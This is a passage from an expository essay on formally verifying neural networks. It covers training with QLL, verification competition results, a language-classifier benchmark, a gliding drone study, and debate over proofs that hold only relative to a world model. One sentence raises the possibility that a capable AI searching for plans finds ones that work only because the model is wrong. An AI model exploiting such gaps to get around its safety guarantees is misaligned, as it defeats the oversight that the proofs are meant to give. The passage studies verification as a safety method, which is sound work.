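Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and shoes, and 340 photographs of dice. They compared QLL with DL2, four fuzzy logics, the logic of Varnai and Dimarogonas (called STL) and ordinary training. They ran each setting five times and did not tune the training separately for each logic. They set λ automatically so that the data and the specification influenced the weights to a comparable degree.

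They then measured success in two ways. They attacked each network, using the same kind of search as in training, and counted the test images for which the attack found no violation. For a random subset of the test images, they also ran Marabou through Vehicle, with 30 seconds to prove or disprove that the constraint held for every permitted change to the image. The table gives the average percentage of images for which Marabou found a proof, with the hardness of STL and QLL set to 5. A dash means they report no result.

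| Constraint | Ordinary training | DL2 | Best fuzzy logic | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes score above all shoes, and vice versa | 19.0 | 31.0 | – | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Exactly one of each pair of opposite dice faces | 6.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Never both of two opposite dice faces | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
| Correct digit scores above a threshold | 2.0 | 24.2 | – | 93.4 | 93.4 |
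| Correct digit scores highest | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 |

Networks trained with the older logics did far worse under verification than under attack. On the last constraint, the network trained with Gödel's fuzzy logic withstood the attack on 94.7% of images, but Marabou proved the constraint for none of them and found counterexamples for nearly all. The attack had used the same fuzzy loss as the training. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same network using the QLL loss, it withstood the attack on only 0.3% of images.

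QLL's advantage is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Flinkow and colleagues write that it beats every competitor on every constraint, but at this setting it ties with STL on the threshold constraint and does slightly worse on "never both". With the best hardness for each, the two logics are about level on "never both", at 82.9% and 82.4%. The often-quoted 97.4% for clothes and shoes comes from a hardness of 1. Results also varied a lot between runs. The 46.0% figure has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and Marabou timed out on another 30% of those images. Accuracy fell slightly, from 97.6% to 96.1% in that case.

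QLL and STL tie on the threshold constraint because it contains no "and" or "or", so they produce the same loss. DL2's loss differs only in being cut off at zero. The jump from 24.2% to 93.4% therefore seems to come from letting the loss go negative, which is not specific to linear logic. The soft connectives probably explain the large gaps between QLL and STL on the first and last constraints. Flinkow and colleagues say they cannot yet adequately explain QLL's performance, and that their small networks and simple constraints do not reflect real applications.

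Even with the best method, most of the dice images failed the "exactly one" constraint, so a network with a low loss still has to be verified. In these experiments, verification took almost nine days of computing and training took less than four. A bound guaranteeing that a network with a low enough loss meets its specification could save much of the verification time, and Flinkow and colleagues list the lack of one as a limitation of their work.

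## How far the guarantees reach

A network trained with a good loss still has to pass the verifier, and somebody has to supply the specification and the world model. Each of these requirements limits what the final theorem covers. Critics of formal verification mostly have large AI systems in mind. The Vehicle group do not claim to verify those, but some of the critics' objections also apply to cars and drones.

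### Network size

Most verifiers specialise in networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If one knows which of these two states each neuron is in, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. But the 300 neurons in each ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

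Verifiers can often rule out huge numbers of combinations at once, but probably not always. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, and most computer scientists believe that no method is always fast for NP-complete problems. The best-known of these problems is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". A network can encode this puzzle. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(c − a − b, 0) outputs 1 when that clause is false and 0 when it is true. If the network has one such neuron for each clause, and a few more to reject inputs other than 0 and 1, then any accepted input that makes every clause neuron output 0 is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

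In practice, verifiers do much better than the worst case suggests. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 queries, each with a time limit. One benchmark consisted of 100 logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks, and four tools solved them all. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main-track queries. It calculates rough bounds on the network's output over a region of inputs, and when the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. The table gives its results on five benchmarks. Parameters are mainly the network's weights.

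| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some ACAS Xu queries originally ran for days or never finished, but three tools now settle all 186 with a time limit of under two minutes each.

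Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner had no trouble with the large image classifier, perhaps because some of its queries let only a single pixel change, which leaves most neurons in the same state. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner failed to resolve 77 of their 200 queries. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the organisers marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks as wrong. The transformer benchmark is also poor at exposing false proofs. Its designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

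The result matters because large language models are transformers too. A transformer multiplies together quantities that all depend on the input, so it does not break into linear pieces as a ReLU network does. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 100,000 times larger.

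Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks this rules out verifying such models. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about", even at a few billion parameters, and that conclusions which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers are irrelevant to the model that runs. This seems right for language models at present, but it is too strong for controllers. The drug-dosing network has only about 9,000 parameters, and a safety margin can absorb rounding errors if somebody proves how large they can get.

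Vehicle does not yet benefit from all the progress in the competition, because it relies on Marabou, which is not among the tools ranked in 2025 or 2026. VNN-LIB 2.0, the query format that Daggitt helped write, should make it easier to call faster tools. Every main-track benchmark used that format in 2026, and the tools could read most of them. The winner settled all 50 queries in a benchmark on adaptive cruise control with non-linear conditions, a kind of specification that Marabou rejects.

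Vehicle trusts whatever the verifier reports, so the verifier needs to be correct as well as fast. The competition's organisers marked one of the winner's answers as wrong, and 94 answers from the tool in fourth place. They eventually want to require proof certificates.

### Requirements worth proving

Cordeiro and colleagues divide network properties into three kinds:

- Geometric properties concern the neighbourhood of known data points, whatever the data mean. Robustness around a given input is the main example. Another is that two networks give similar outputs for the same input.
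- Hyper-properties demand something of every input, including those far from the data. Global robustness is one.
- Domain-specific properties come from the meaning of the data. An example is the ACAS Xu requirement about an intruder straight ahead, known as Property 3.

Property 3 is worth proving because a pilot can see why breaking it would be dangerous. The 47 ACAS Xu counterexamples show that networks do break requirements of this kind.

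No useful classifier can be globally robust, which would require its label to stay the same under small changes to every input. A classifier that gives more than one label has a boundary between them, where the slightest change to the input can change the label. A variant called confidence-based robustness avoids this problem by exempting inputs near the boundary.

Where nobody can define correct behaviour, researchers mostly fall back on robustness in small regions around known examples. Cordeiro and colleagues say this is because the data manifold, the set of inputs a network will actually receive, usually has no precise mathematical definition. The regions can be very small. In one competition benchmark, which tests an indoor robot's vision, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

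A robust network can still be wrong, like a digit classifier that answers "7" to every image. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under small changes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained with current methods on small colour photographs in ten categories. One network labelled 84% of the images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 66% when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, labelled 57% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35%. These figures cover only the test images and small changes to them.

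The group concede that Vehicle does not easily extend to language or vision. Marco Casadio, Komendantskaya and two colleagues have tried a partial solution for language, the safeNLP benchmark, which covers two filters that recognise certain kinds of question to a chatbot. One detects users asking whether the chatbot is human, since EU law requires an honest answer, and the other detects medical questions.

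An existing language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. To get a specification, the group reworded each sentence many times and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists. The network must give the right label everywhere in the box. The competition's winner proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662, although the group had trained the networks to be robust on such boxes.

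These results are hard to interpret whether verification succeeds or fails. A counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any actual sentence. A proof covers only the rewordings inside the box, so it may miss ones that nobody thought of. The proofs also apply only to the small classifier, not to the language model that supplies its input or to the chatbot's reply.

The method is best suited to tasks that are hard to compute but easy to specify. For example, the networks in another competition benchmark predict how to run a power grid, replacing a large optimisation calculation, and the requirements are physical limits on generators, voltages and transmission lines. The winner proved 62 of the 69 queries and found counterexamples to six.

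### A drone that was hard to specify and harder to verify

Verification tools can fail even on small networks with a well-understood task. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a centimetre-scale drone that imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber and might one day monitor weather or pollution. Every half second, a neural network with 11 hidden neurons shifts the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight downward path.

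Ideally, the group would have proved that the drone, from any starting state, eventually comes close to the path and stays close forever. No available tool could do this. Marabou does not support the differential equations that describe the flight, and CORA, a tool for computing which states a system can reach, does not support unlimited time. The group therefore split the problem in two.

Kessler and colleagues used Vehicle and Marabou to check whether the controller, examined on its own, always pitches the drone down when it is far enough above the path. For an ordinary network, "far enough" meant 46 units, and the best of the specification-trained networks reduced this to 27. The matching property below the path needed 42 units for every network. These distances are large, since the drone's horizontal position in the data covers only about 41 units, and Kessler and colleagues call such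 wide regions useless in real applications. Another property, that the controller makes only moderate adjustments near the path, failed at every distance.

They used CORA to examine the flight itself over 20 seconds. An adversarially trained controller brought the drone within 2 units of the path, while the ordinary one did not. But this analysis was possible only with simplified equations and with five of the six starting values fixed, so that only the starting height varied over a range, and some runs took more than eight hours.

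Some obstacles were mundane. Marabou could not compare two runs of the same network, so the group had to put two copies of it in one file. CORA did not support rescaled inputs, so they had to build the rescaling into the network as extra layers. VNN-LIB 2.0 removes the first problem, at least in the query format, because one query can now refer to several runs.

The physics will be harder to overcome. The dosing proof covers unlimited time because an exact formula gives the drug concentration, which rises to a single peak and then falls. The drone's equations have no comparably simple solution. Training also contributed to the problem, because the networks learned by imitating a conventional controller, which does not ensure that they satisfy the properties. The case is evidence against the idea that a small network and an engineer's clear aim are enough, though it is from 2025 and the tools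 have improved since.

### Proof relative to a model

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to relying on a world model. A 2024 paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves an AI system safe relative to the other two. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough, and would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why.

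The objection does apply to Vehicle. Suppose the car's sensor can be wrong by 0.3, not 0.25 as the model assumes. A car at the edge of the road may then get a reading of 3.3, which is outside the range Marabou checked. Even for readings inside that range, the last line of the induction becomes 1.25 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 2.15, which is above the required limit of 2. The theorem is still true, but its assumptions no longer hold for this car. The drone study has a similar weakness, because its model is two-dimensional and has no turbulence, although the drone is meant to travel on the wind.

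But moving the problem can be useful. The proof replaces a general worry about the car with two claims that engineers can test separately, one about the sensor and one about the wind. If tests show that the sensor error can reach 0.3, engineers can work out from the proof that the controller's bound has to fall from 1.25 to 1.1 and the range of readings has to widen to 3.3. Marabou can then check the network again. Even a proof about a hand-written controller would need the same model of the car. The work also includes thinking about what could go wrong, which somebody has to do before writing the specification.

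The objection is much stronger against larger claims about advanced AI. Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA-synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Such a proof would require a model of human biology that Hatfield-Dodds thinks is something like a thousand years of progress away. Proving a general-purpose AI assistant safe would require a model of the people and institutions it deals with, and Vehicle has no method for building or testing such a model. A capable system that searches for effective plans might also find plans that work because the model is wrong.

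### Verified software in place of networks

To get around the size problem, Tegmark proposes in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems write ordinary software to be deployed instead of the network, together with a proof that the software meets a specification written by a person. The proof may be too long for anyone to read, but Tegmark says a checker of about 300 lines of Python can confirm it. In tests by Tegmark and colleagues, AI systems produced both code and proof for 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, three languages with tools for proving programs correct.

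This would work well for the car. The controller c(x, y) = y − 2x makes c(x, y) + 2x − y exactly zero, so one line of code satisfies the specification and no network verifier is needed. Neural networks are worth using only where neither humans nor AI can write an adequate program. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours AI-written verified software but doubts that it will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If it doesn't, there will still be networks to verify, and Vehicle can help with those whose task somebody can specify.

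The funding agency ARIA has also moved towards verified software. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, the director of its Safeguarded AI programme, says the agency abandoned its search for a team to develop specialised AI because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected. He thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway.

ARIA is instead expanding the toolkit for models, specifications and proofs, the strand that includes Komendantskaya and Atkey's project. The toolkit was originally for controlling physical systems, and it will now also cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall to protect connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. AI systems would write code that carries a proof, and a small trusted program would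 check the proof. Dalrymple argues that this is harder to cheat than ordinary testing, because the proof has to cover every case.

AI will probably make proofs about whole systems much easier to produce. Tegmark reports that AI systems given finished code proved that it met its specification in 68% of tests one year and 96% the next. AI may also be able to find intermediate conditions, such as the car's bound of 1.25, which Vehicle's users have to find themselves.

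AI can also help to build better verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to create Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, where it settled 3,108 of the main-track queries, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. But it proved only 111 of the 200 transformer queries, and better programming is unlikely to remove the worst-case difficulty of verification.

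People must still decide what the software is supposed to do. Engineers can specify which messages a firewall may let through, but nobody can yet write an equivalent specification for a pedestrian detector, whether it is a neural network or a program that an AI system wrote.
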